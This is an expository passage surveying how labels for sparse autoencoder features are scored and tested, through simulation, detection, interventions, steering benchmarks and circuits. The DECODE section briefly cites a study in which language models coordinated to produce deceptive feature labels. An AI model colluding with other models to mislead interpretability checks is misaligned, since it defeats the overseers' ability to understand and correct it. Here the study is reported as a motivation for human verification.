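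Paulo and colleagues also describe a surprisal score, which measures how much a language model's loss on a passage falls when the label is placed before it. A good label should lower the loss more on passages that activate the feature than on those that don't.

Researchers implement these scores in different ways. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, for example, the scorer in a simulation predicts one number for a whole text instead of one per token. The study found that pipeline choices dominate the variance in autointerpretability scores. A simulation score of 0.8 in one study is therefore not comparable with 0.8 in another. It is safest to compare units that the same researchers scored in the same way.

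### Scores in the founding studies

Bricken and colleagues also used simulation, but with more varied excerpts than Bills and colleagues used. For each feature, Claude predicted the feature's activity on 540 tokens, in 60 excerpts of nine tokens each. Thirty excerpts covered the whole range of the feature's activity, ten were random, and the other 20 contained the feature's most strongly activating tokens in different contexts. Claude's predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

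The score depends heavily on the mixture of excerpts. A feature is inactive on nearly all ordinary text, so Bricken and colleagues also tried weighting the excerpts by how often each level of activity occurs. Many features' scores then fell close to zero. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000, and a scorer with a good label predicts every firing but also raises one false alarm per 1,000 tokens. Only one in eleven of its predicted firings is then correct, and the correlation is about 0.3. Under this weighting, a label that leads the scorer to predict zero almost everywhere can score higher than one that describes the feature well. Without the weighting, the score understates how much false alarms would matter in real use.

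Another test used the same labels to predict each feature's effect on the output. Claude received 100 tokens for each feature and judged whether each token could plausibly come next when the feature fires. Half the tokens were random, and half had high logit weights, excluding the top ten, which the explainer had already seen. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

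Cunningham and colleagues used simulation to compare their features in the residual stream with four alternatives, scoring 150 directions of each type at each layer:

- the single coordinates of the residual stream
- random directions
- principal components (PCA), which are perpendicular directions that account for as much variance as possible
- independent components (ICA), which are directions whose strengths are as statistically independent as possible

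The learned features scored far higher than all four in the early layers. By layer 4, they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features in late layers may be more complex, and are often best explained by their effects on the output, which were not part of the explainer's input. The single coordinates were no easier to interpret than random directions, as we would expect if the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning. In the MLP layers, where each coordinate is a neuron, many learned features scored higher than the neurons.

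Beating the alternatives did not always mean having a good label. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, had these labels and scores:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| The number "5", with weaker activity for personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
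| Legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

The average score is about 0.31. These scores come from five excerpts with high activity and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. On random excerpts alone, every type of direction scored much lower, though the learned features still scored highest, especially in early layers. Only the most common features are likely to activate strongly in a random sample this small, so the lower scores probably underestimate how well the labels fit.

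### A label as a set of strings

The tests so far use text on which the unit is known to fire, plus some random text. Jing Huang and colleagues also started from the label in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the 2023 audit of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. They generated strings that fit each label and checked whether the neuron fired on them.

To do this, they treated a label as the name of a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", and also for phrases such as "the year before 2002". The label is correct if, for every string q in the test,

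the neuron's activation on q is above zero if and only if q belongs to the set

There are infinitely many ways to refer to the same thing, so the test uses a finite sample of the full set. It also needs strings outside the set, such as "pizza" or "$5.75".

A label can be wrong in two ways. In a Type I error, the neuron doesn't fire on a string in the set. In a Type II error, it fires on a string outside the set. Precision is the share of strings in the set on which the neuron fires, and recall is the share of the neuron's firings that are on strings in the set. Both measure how well the label predicts the neuron's firing. Bricken and colleagues instead tested how well the Arabic-script feature detects its concept, so precision and recall swap places. Precision here corresponds to their sensitivity, and recall to their specificity.

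For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence using each one. To look for Type II errors, Huang and colleagues searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each string fit the label. They then checked the results by hand, found that more than 95% of the sentences were valid, and removed the rest along with any ambiguous cases.

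The test covered only labels that had scored at least 0.8 in simulation, using a random sample of 300 from about 1,700. (OpenAI's summary of the original study gives a smaller total, just over 1,000.) Even for these high-scoring labels, the neuron failed to fire on about a third of the strings that matched the label (average precision was 0.64), and about half of its firings were on other strings (average recall was 0.50). The average F1, which combines the two measures, was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for randomly chosen neurons, so the labels did contain real information.

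One neuron had the label "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class every Wednesday evening, but not on "Thursday" at the start of another sentence. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Huang and colleagues found that the neuron consistently fired on names of internet platforms, such as "Google" and "Facebook", after the word "on". The days it missed did not follow "on". The neuron therefore seems to respond partly to a grammatical pattern in which days of the week are common.

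Some labels named the right subject but missed that the neuron also responded to its opposite. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" was about as active on words for large changes, such as "drastic" and "enormous", as on words for small ones. In a sample of 100 labels with Type II errors, at least six involved opposites. Most of the others involved an unrelated but coherent concept, as we would expect from polysemantic neurons. The figures may therefore be worse than they would be for sparse autoencoder features.

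The audit also included an intervention test, which asks whether changing a neuron changes the output as its label implies.

### How a wrong label gets a perfect score

F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so among these labels a higher simulation score did not mean a more accurate label. But all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, so the score may still separate terrible labels from decent ones.

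Huang and colleagues explain how the two measures can differ so much. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label says "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, so its precision is 0.50 if the test uses the two years equally often. The simulation score comes from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", which fits the label, so the error can only show up if one of the random five contains "2001".

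If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the probability of this is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. The wrong label therefore escapes detection 99.5% of the time, and a scorer that predicts everything else correctly gives it a perfect score. More random excerpts would help only slowly. It would take about 700 to have an even chance of including "2001", and about 3,000 to have a 95% chance. Generating strings from the label is much more efficient, because half of the test sentences would then contain "2001".

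The same argument applies to detection when its non-activating passages are chosen at random. It matters more for a large dictionary, where many features are rare and specific and the passages that could expose an error are also rare.

Generating strings works only if it is clear what a label covers. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the words "related to". One label is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover pizza toppings, all Italian food, or both. Another is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and it is unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Two people could test such a label fairly and get different results. A vague label is also hard to refute, because almost any activation can count as related.

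Huang and colleagues suggest that labels may be better written in a formal language, such as a programming language. The detectors that Bricken and colleagues wrote for Arabic script and DNA are labels of this kind. They make exact predictions, but the DNA detector rejected real sequences that contained a space. For most concepts, nobody knows how to write such a program, so a more realistic improvement is to ask explainers for labels with clear boundaries.

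### Scores for a random model

A high score is evidence that a label fits its feature, but it doesn't show that the feature reflects something the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues examined this by reading, by hand, features from the model whose weights they had shuffled. They could interpret the features that fired on a single token, but hardly any others.

In the automatic simulation test, however, the median score was higher for the shuffled model's features than for the trained model's. The shuffled model had more features that fired on only one token, and a scorer can easily predict those from a label that names the token. When Bricken and colleagues excluded single-token features, the trained model's features scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons. The trained model's features also scored higher on the next-token test, with a median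 of 74%. The shuffled model's median was 50%, which is no better than guessing.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports similar average scores for trained and random models in several of the settings tested, according to a summary by Lamsiyah and colleagues. This is consistent with the finding that a shuffled model's features are mostly uninterpretable, because that finding came from people reading the features, not from automatic scores. The automatic scores in the two studies agree, and both suggest that an average score needs to be compared with a random model's score.

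An autoencoder can still find features for single tokens in a random model because every token starts with its own vector. The random layers scramble these vectors but mostly keep them distinct.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead keeps the language model's trained weights and freezes part of the autoencoder at random values. If such an autoencoder did as well as a normal one, the result could not be due to the directions or activity patterns that normal training finds. In one test, classifiers used a few features at a time to recognize concepts, and the frozen versions did only modestly worse than fully trained autoencoders. Apparently, a trained model's activation vectors contain so much information that even partly random features capture a useful amount.

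*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also compares automatic interpretability scores, which were about 0.87 for the frozen versions and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. A high score therefore doesn't show that training found the right directions. Cunningham and colleagues tested random directions that did much worse in early layers, but a frozen autoencoder still trains its other parts, which may be enough to make its features easy to label.

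| Control | What stays the same | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random or shuffled language model | The text and the way the autoencoder learns | Patterns in the text are enough to produce the score |
| Random parts in the autoencoder | The trained language model | The score doesn't depend on training the frozen parts |
| Randomly paired labels and units | The labels, the units and the text | The score doesn't depend on what the label says |

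Huang and colleagues used the control in the last row, and their test passed it with an F1 of 0.00. The control became much harder to beat when they let a classifier combine several neurons. A classifier using the 16 neurons whose labels were most similar to the label under test reached an F1 of 0.73, but one using 16 random neurons reached 0.69. With enough units to choose from, a classifier can find most concepts whether or not the labels are right.

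### One label, many features

Each of these scores measures how well a label fits one feature, so it can't show whether the label also fits other features. For example, on a mixture of base64 and ordinary English, the label "base64 strings" would score well for all three of the base64 features that Bricken and colleagues found.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls such a shared label a collision. It examines the largest public collection of labels written by human experts, released by the developers of sparse feature circuits, and finds that 82.1% of the features share a label with another feature. It also proves that a collision has no effect on any score that only measures how well a label predicts one feature's activity. Collisions occur partly because a dictionary can have millions of features, while there are far fewer short phrases that an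 annotator would naturally use.

Labels that collide can still be accurate. The people who wrote them presumably wanted to make each feature understandable, not to give it a unique name. A shared label may be enough for someone who wants to know roughly what a group of features does. Sharing is a more serious problem for someone who searches a dictionary by label for a feature to switch off, because the search may return several candidates with no way to choose among them.

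The proposed remedy is discrimination scoring, which judges a label by how well it distinguishes its feature from others. Researchers can partly achieve this in detection by replacing the random non-activating passages with passages that activate features with similar directions. If the label is too general, the scorer will wrongly accept many of these passages. A more specific label, such as "base64 strings that are mostly digits", would score better. For some pairs of features, however, no label could distinguish them, because the autoencoder has divided a concept in a way that doesn't match any difference in meaning.

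Lamsiyah and colleagues use a similar standard to grade the evidence for a label. A label that rests only on selected activating examples has weak support. Correct predictions on new examples, both activating and non-activating, give moderate support. Strong support requires counterexamples that are hard to tell apart from true cases, and evidence that the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Most labels in public dictionaries come from an explainer given selected examples, so without further tests they have only weak support.

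### Is the direction or the label at fault?

When a label scores badly, the explainer may have missed a clear pattern, or the feature may not have one. A better explainer would help only in the first case. In the second, the researcher would need a better dictionary. Kim and colleagues built DECODE, an interactive program, to help people tell these cases apart. They also wanted a check on a process in which language models both write and judge the labels. They cite a 2025 study in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels.

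The test used a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature came with 20 activating passages, spread evenly over four levels of activity. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each wrote a label for every feature, and each label had a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score. Agreement among the three explainers was taken as a sign that a label might be reliable.

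A user of DECODE works in three stages:

1. Compare pairs of features with similar directions, and look for pairs that divide one concept arbitrarily.
2. Read the activating passages of the remaining features, and decide whether the labels describe what they have in common.
3. For each feature whose labels don't fit, decide whether the labels miss a visible pattern or the passages have no pattern.

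The first stage can reveal faults that are invisible in any single feature. One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while a similar feature fired only on "state". Each label was accurate by itself, but comparing the two features showed that the first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", which the second covered instead.

Three researchers with experience in interpretability each worked through the dictionary in about two hours. They judged a small number of cases by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the remaining features. The final shares were:

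| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels fit | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| The activating passages have no coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| The labels miss a pattern in spelling or word form | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| The labels miss a topic or context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

By this count, the dictionary caused five to nine times as many failures as the labels did. If that is right, most of the improvement would have to come from better dictionaries rather than better explainers.

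The percentages are less reliable than their agreement suggests. Each expert assigned a final category to only 85 to 106 features by hand, so the classifier decided more than 99% of the total. Kim and colleagues checked the results on 233 features that one of them had categorized separately with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' own judgments had an average F1 across the five categories of 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's had only 0.23 to 0.29. The 233 features included many difficult cases, so the classifier may do better on the rest of the dictionary. Even so, the table supports only a rough conclusion about the most common fault and little about the smaller categories.

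In the same check, Kim and colleagues tested automatic measures alone by replacing the experts with fixed thresholds on similarity and label scores. Of the features with no coherent pattern, the thresholds identified only 10% and classified 58% as having labels that fit. The experts, together with their classifiers, identified between 67% and 87%.

A feature without a visible pattern in its activating passages may still have a clear function. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that polysemantic features and features best described by their effect on the output may each need their own category. DECODE shows users only the text that activates a feature, so a feature that reliably raises the probability of certain next words could look like noise.

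## Testing whether a labelled direction causes what its label says

The scores described so far measure how well a label predicts when a unit is active. A label could score well on all of them even if the model never used the unit.

Researchers therefore distinguish information that a model encodes from information that it uses. A model encodes a concept if someone can read the concept from its activation vectors. It uses the concept if changing that part of the vectors changes the output in the way the concept implies. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, 512 neurons feed into a residual stream of 128 dimensions, so at least 384 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the output. A direction in this part of the space could track Arabic script perfectly, yet removing it would not change any prediction.

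To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change that direction and look at the output, as Bricken and colleagues did when they ablated the Arabic-script feature. In a good test, researchers also use the label to predict what the new output should be.

### Copying a value from one run into another

The 2023 audit of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, includes a test of this kind. It uses an interchange intervention, which replaces a value inside the model during one run with the value from the same place in another run. For a neuron with the label "years", it works as follows:

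1. Give the model the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Give the model "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the recorded value and let the model compute everything else as usual.
3. Check whether the answer is 2001.

Without the intervention, the model answers the second prompt with 2024. If the model gets the year from this neuron, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer is still 2024, any information about the year in the neuron does not affect the model's answer on this task. This test is stricter than setting the neuron to zero, because general damage to the model could produce many wrong answers but would rarely produce exactly 2001.

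Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of prompt pairs for which the altered run gives the expected answer. The model must first solve the task perfectly without intervention, so that a failure can't be due to the model's mistakes on the task itself.

A label alone doesn't determine which task should be used to test it. A neuron labelled "numerical values" might detect a number if it is in the first layer, while one with the same label in a middle layer might compare two numbers. The team therefore used two tasks for each concept. For numbers, the model had to convert miles to kilometres in one task and compare two years in the other. For locations, one task was to name a country's capital. The concepts also included verbs and time expressions, and together they covered about 80,000 labels, or 27% of the total.

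The team intervened on groups of neurons as well as single ones. They ranked neurons by GPT-4's confidence that the label fitted, and copied the values of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to all of them. They compared this ranking with a random one and with one based on correlation, which ranked neurons highest if they were active on the concept's tokens and inactive on other tokens.

On most tasks, using GPT-4's labels to choose which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did better than random choice but still far worse than correlation.

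The tasks were possible, since the 20% of first-layer neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of that layer's effect. But 20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 neurons, and the team found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. The comparison also favours correlation, because it ranked neurons by their activity on the test inputs, while GPT-4 wrote its labels from unrelated text. And a failed test does not prove a label wrong, because the neuron might matter for an untested task.

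### Changing learned features instead of neurons

If a concept is spread over hundreds of neurons, editing it through a direction that combines them should take fewer changes than editing the neurons individually. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". In a second version of the text, "Vanessa" replaces "Bob". They tried to make the model respond to the first text as if it had read the second, while changing as few features as possible.

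They ran both texts through the model and the autoencoder. At every token of the first text, they then replaced the residual-stream vector x with

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ

where cⱼ is the activity of feature j on the first text, c̄ⱼ is its activity at the same position in the second, and dⱼ is its direction. The sum covers only the features they chose to change. They measured success with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero if the two are identical. A low value means that the altered run predicts almost the same next tokens as a normal run on the text with Vanessa.

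An automatic search, ACDC, ranked the features by how much changing each one reduced the divergence, averaged over 50 examples. Cunningham and colleagues ran the same search on principal components. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the learned features reached a given divergence with fewer changes than the principal components, and with smaller changes to the vector. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the advantage must come from the sparsity.

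The researchers could not get the divergence as low with sparser dictionaries, however many features they changed. This is because changing every feature makes x′ equal to the reconstruction of the second text's vector plus the first text's reconstruction error. The second text's error is never copied, and a sparser dictionary leaves more information in that error.

This experiment shows that the dictionary isolates a behaviour better than principal components do. Because the search chose features by their effects rather than their labels, the experiment doesn't test whether anyone could have picked the right features by reading the labels.

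A smaller case study by Cunningham and colleagues comes closer to testing a label. One feature fires on apostrophes, and switching it off lowers the score of "s" more than that of any other token. Two other features also fire on apostrophes, but in words such as "they'll" and "don't". The first feature's effect suggests the label "apostrophes before an s", which is more precise than "apostrophes", the label we might reasonably choose if we looked only at the tokens on which it fires.

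### Changing one attribute and leaving the others

An edit can have the intended effect and still change far more than its label implies. Copying everything the model has stored about Tokyo into a sentence about Paris would change the continent to Asia, but also the country and the language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether an edit changes the intended attribute and whether it leaves the others alone.

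Suppose a method has found a feature, or a group of features, for a city's continent. The researcher copies its value from the prompt "Tokyo is a large city" into "Paris is in the continent of". The model should now answer "Asia". When the researcher makes the same change in "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French".

The benchmark turns these two requirements into two scores. Cause is the share of cases in which the target attribute takes the second city's value. Iso, short for isolation, is the share of cases in which a different attribute keeps its original value, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is

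Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

A method can get an overall score of 0.5 without separating anything. Changing nothing gives a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1. Replacing everything about Paris with everything about Tokyo gives a Cause of about 1 and an Iso of about 0. Only scores above 0.5 are therefore evidence of separation.

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For cities, it has 3,552 names, six attributes and 150 prompt templates. Huang and colleagues kept mainly the cases the model answered correctly without intervention, and tested each method on entities or templates that were not in its training data. Even a perfect method might not score 1, because the model may not store every attribute separately. For example, a city's country determines its continent, so a model may be unable to represent a Paris that is in Japan but still in Europe.

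The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on one type of activation vector from Llama2-7B, using 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. They then trained a sparse linear classifier to predict an attribute from these features and kept the features with large enough weights. This selects features that encode the attribute, but the model may not use them.

The best method was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to search for directions that produce the right answer when their values are copied between runs. The version for RAVEL is trained on examples of both requirements: changing the target attribute and keeping the others the same. Its training therefore matches almost exactly what the benchmark measures, while the autoencoder is trained without information about which attributes matter. The result shows that there are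 better directions for these attributes than the ones the autoencoder supplied. But DAS can only find them for a concept that someone has already named and collected examples for.

### Editing a feature without losing the rest

The autoencoder was also at a disadvantage in RAVEL because it loses any information its features don't reconstruct. DAS avoids this loss by rotating the activation vector, changing some coordinates and rotating it back. Huang and colleagues warn that the larger the autoencoder's loss is, the less faithful the method is to the model.

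Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a simple way to avoid the problem. Let h be the original activation vector, z the list of feature activities, D the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, b the constant offset, and e the reconstruction error. Then

h = b + Dz + e

Suppose a researcher wants to change the activities from z to z′. Replacing h with b + Dz′ makes the change but also deletes e. Any effect on the output could then come from the edited feature, from the missing error, or from both. The solution is to put the error back:

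h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

This adds only the change made by the edit. For example, suppose h is (3, 1, 0.5) and the autoencoder, with one feature for each of the first two coordinates, reconstructs it as (3, 1, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0, 0.5). Switching off the second feature should give (3, 0, 0.5), but decoding the edited features without adding back the error gives (3, 0, 0). If the model's answer depends on the third coordinate, the researcher may wrongly attribute the resulting change to the second feature.

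Leaving out the error can do a lot of damage even if nobody edits a feature, as the rise in Pythia-70M's perplexity showed. A researcher can check for this by setting z′ equal to z, which leaves the output exactly the same if the error is included. The ablation of the Arabic-script feature and the indirect-object experiment both kept the error.

Even with the error kept, switching off the feature leaves in place any part of the concept that is in e. A large edit can also produce a vector unlike any that the model normally computes, and the model's response may then be poor evidence of how it usually behaves. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest several controls, including edits of the same size in random directions, replacement values that occur on real text, and checks on tasks that the edit should not affect.

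An edit with no effect is also hard to interpret. The model may store the same information in several places, or later components that are usually inactive may take over when an earlier one stops working. A feature can therefore be part of the normal computation even if removing it changes nothing.

### An edit that works through an unused path

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show that copying a direction's value can change the answer as expected even when the model does not normally get its answer from that direction.

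Copying the value of a unit direction v from prompt A into prompt B changes B's activation vector to

h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

where p_A and p_B are the dot products of v with the two prompts' vectors. For the edit to work, v has to differ between the prompts, and moving along v has to affect the output. But these two properties can come from different parts of v. One part can differ between the prompts without affecting anything later, and the other can affect the output without normally differing between the prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first part disconnected and the second dormant.

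A version of this example by Lamsiyah and colleagues uses three coordinates. Suppose the model's output is the sum of the second and third coordinates, and the first has no effect. Prompt A produces the vector (2, 0, 1) and prompt B produces (0, 0, 0), so their outputs are 1 and 0. The third coordinate causes the whole difference.

The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) mixes the first two coordinates. Its dot product is 1.41 with A's vector and 0 with B's, so copying A's value into B adds 1.41v, which gives (1, 1, 0). The output is now 1, as for prompt A, although the third coordinate is still 0. The edit moved information from a coordinate that doesn't affect the output into one that the model doesn't use for this task.

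Testing the parts of v separately reveals the problem:

| What the researcher copies from A into B | Resulting vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The direction v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| The first coordinate only | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The second coordinate only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The third coordinate only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in a real language model performing the indirect-object task. Earlier work had shown that one MLP layer contributes almost nothing to the answer. Yet using DAS, they found a single direction in that layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, and copying its value changed the answer. They found similar directions in experiments on factual recall, which may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact by changing a layer's weights even when that layer didn't seem to store the fact.

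Another possible explanation is that the layer does carry the information, but in two directions whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their results suggest that every MLP layer between two components that pass the information along would have to contain such a pair.

MLP layers are particularly prone to this illusion because they have many directions that don't affect the output. Makelov and colleagues argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to it. They found one that encodes the same information about names and confirmed its role with further experiments on how the model uses it.

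Sparse autoencoders are probably less likely than DAS to find a direction that works through a dormant path. DAS looks for any direction that produces the right answer, whereas an autoencoder is trained only to rebuild activation vectors, and including a dormant part that barely varies would do little to improve the result. The risk increases again if a researcher tries thousands of features and keeps those with the desired effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues would then count the effect as moderate evidence for the feature's role. For strong evidence, they also expect tests of other possible paths.

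### Steering compared with simpler methods

Steering is another way to test a label. If a feature promotes formal language, raising its activity should make the text more formal. This test shows whether someone can rely on the label to control the output. For the reason just given, it doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature to produce formal text.

The simplest alternative needs no dictionary. Difference-in-means takes the average activation vector over text that has a property, such as being in German, and subtracts the average over text that doesn't. The result Δ is a direction, and the researcher adds it to each activation vector at a chosen strength α:

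h′ = h + αΔ/‖Δ‖

*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compared steering with sparse autoencoder features against prompting, fine-tuning and simple directions of this kind. The model had to follow an instruction while working a given concept into its response. Prompting the model to include the concept generally worked better than fine-tuning it or changing its activation vectors. The autoencoder features also steered worse than simple baselines, including difference-in-means.

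A later benchmark, *CLaS-Bench* by Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. A classifier identifies the language of each answer, and a second language model rates whether the answer is relevant and coherent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two results, so it is low if either is low. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

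| Method | Answers in the right language (%) | Relevance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means in the residual stream | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Prompt with an instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 |
| Prompt with an instruction in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 |
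| Difference-in-means on autoencoder features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 |

The autoencoder version mostly failed to change the language, though the model's answers were usually still relevant. Overall scores ranged from 85.4 for Chinese to 6.1 for Tibetan.

The two difference-in-means methods are more closely related than their scores suggest. The difference between two average activation vectors equals the decoded difference between the average feature activities plus the difference between the average reconstruction errors. At the same layer, the two methods' directions would therefore differ only because of what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Gurgurov and colleagues restored each vector's own error after the edit, so the edit did not damage the vector, but the steering direction still lacked any information about language that the features miss. This fits Qian and Scherrer's failure to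 reproduce the language switch in Gemma 3 with dictionary features.

The two methods also scale their edits differently. The autoencoder version scales the vector of feature changes to length α and then decodes it, so edits with the same α can move the activation vector by different distances. Suppose α = 5 and the edit raises one feature and lowers another by the same amount. If the two features' directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the activation vector moves by 5. If they are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5, it moves by about 3.5.

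Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against attributing the whole gap to the dictionary. The residual-stream score comes from layer 20 and the autoencoder score from layer 25, and the researchers had autoencoders for only five layers. The autoencoder's strength is also reported inconsistently, as 5 in the table of selected settings and 15 in the discussion of which setting worked best. The comparison therefore supports one complete procedure over another. But the missing layers are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because layer 20 was one of the five and the autoencoder did no better there. Gurgurov and colleagues also suggest that the autoencoder's training data may not have covered all the languages well.

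How steering compares with prompting depends on the model. In Aya-Expanse-8B, a model designed for multilingual use, the two prompts scored 90.2 and 88.9 and difference-in-means scored 83.1. The gain from steering can also depend on the exact prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which amplifying a set of sentiment features in Gemma-2-2B raised the F1 score for classifying sentiment from 45.3 to 82.5 with one prompt, but only from 86.4 to 89.4 with another.

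### Choosing better features

*CLaS-Bench* doesn't test labels, because its autoencoder method works without knowing what any feature stands for. The method changes many features at once, in proportion to how much their average activity differs between languages. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cheng-Ting Chou and colleagues that instead changed a single feature in the middle or later layers. This change switched the output to the target language in up to 90% of cases while preserving the meaning. That is a best case from a different set-up, but it suggests that changing one well-chosen feature can work much better than using averages over the whole dictionary.

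Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make a similar argument about *AxBench*. They used a supervised procedure to select and label features, and found that steering with these features came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights. When they used only the interpretability-based parts of the procedure, the selected features' effects still matched their labels surprisingly well.

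If this result holds up, the dictionaries already contained useful steering directions, and much of the poor performance came from choosing the wrong features. This would fit the finding by Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues that labels written from excerpts often miss a feature's effects.

The improvement relies on supervision, however, and a researcher with labelled examples of a concept can also calculate a difference-in-means direction without training a dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend including such directions in the comparison before training a dictionary to control outputs. They see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders when researchers want to discover concepts they had not thought of, or to use the same set of features for many questions.

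## Using labelled directions to explain what a model computes

A label describes a single feature. To explain how a model produces an answer, researchers also have to find out how features affect each other. For example, one feature may detect a plural subject, and a later feature may use that information to make a plural verb more likely. Researchers call a set of features connected in this way a circuit.

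### Features linked through the text

The features in a one-layer model all sit in the same layer, so they can't act on each other within a single pass, only through the text that the model writes. A feature raises the probability of a token, the model writes that token, and the token activates the same feature or a different one. Bricken and colleagues described such systems as finite state automata, which are simple machines that move between a fixed set of states.

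The Arabic-script feature forms the simplest kind of automaton. It makes more Arabic script likely, so it tends to stay active. The base64 features for letters and digits form a slightly larger automaton. Both raise the logits of roughly the same tokens, except that the digit feature has much lower weights for digits. This is probably because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into a single token, so one digit token rarely follows another. After a digit token, the model therefore mostly writes letters, which activate the letter feature.

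In a one-layer model, logit weights are enough to find these links. In a deeper model, researchers also have to trace how features in early layers affect those in later layers.

### Scoring each feature's effect on an output

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced such links in Pythia-70M. They trained sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the residual stream and on the attention and MLP outputs in every layer.

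One of their tasks was to make a verb agree with its subject. "The teacher" should lead to "is" and "The teachers" to "are", so they measured the model's preference as

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

A feature's effect is how much m would change on the first text if the feature had its value from the second text. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.4 and "are" a probability of 0.1, so m is ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ −1.39. If changing the feature makes both probabilities 0.25, m rises to 0 and the feature's effect is 1.39.

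Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every feature. A much faster estimate multiplies the change in the feature's value by the slope of m, which gradient calculations provide for all features at once. But the slope at the starting value can be misleading. Suppose a feature has no effect below a value of 1, adds 1 to m for each unit above that, and would rise from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Marks and colleagues found that this method underestimated effects in the earliest parts of the model, and instead averaged the slope at ten points between the two values. In the example, the slope is 1 at seven of the ten points, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1.

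They keep the features whose estimated effects exceed a threshold, then score the links between them in a similar way and keep the strongest. They also include each reconstruction error in the circuit as an error node. These errors account for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activation vectors. An error node has no label, but its score shows how much of the behaviour depends on information that the dictionary doesn't capture.

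To test a circuit, Marks and colleagues set every node outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. A circuit of features and error nodes needed fewer than 100 nodes to account for most of the performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison somewhat favours the feature circuit, because each error node is a whole vector and can contain far more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance.

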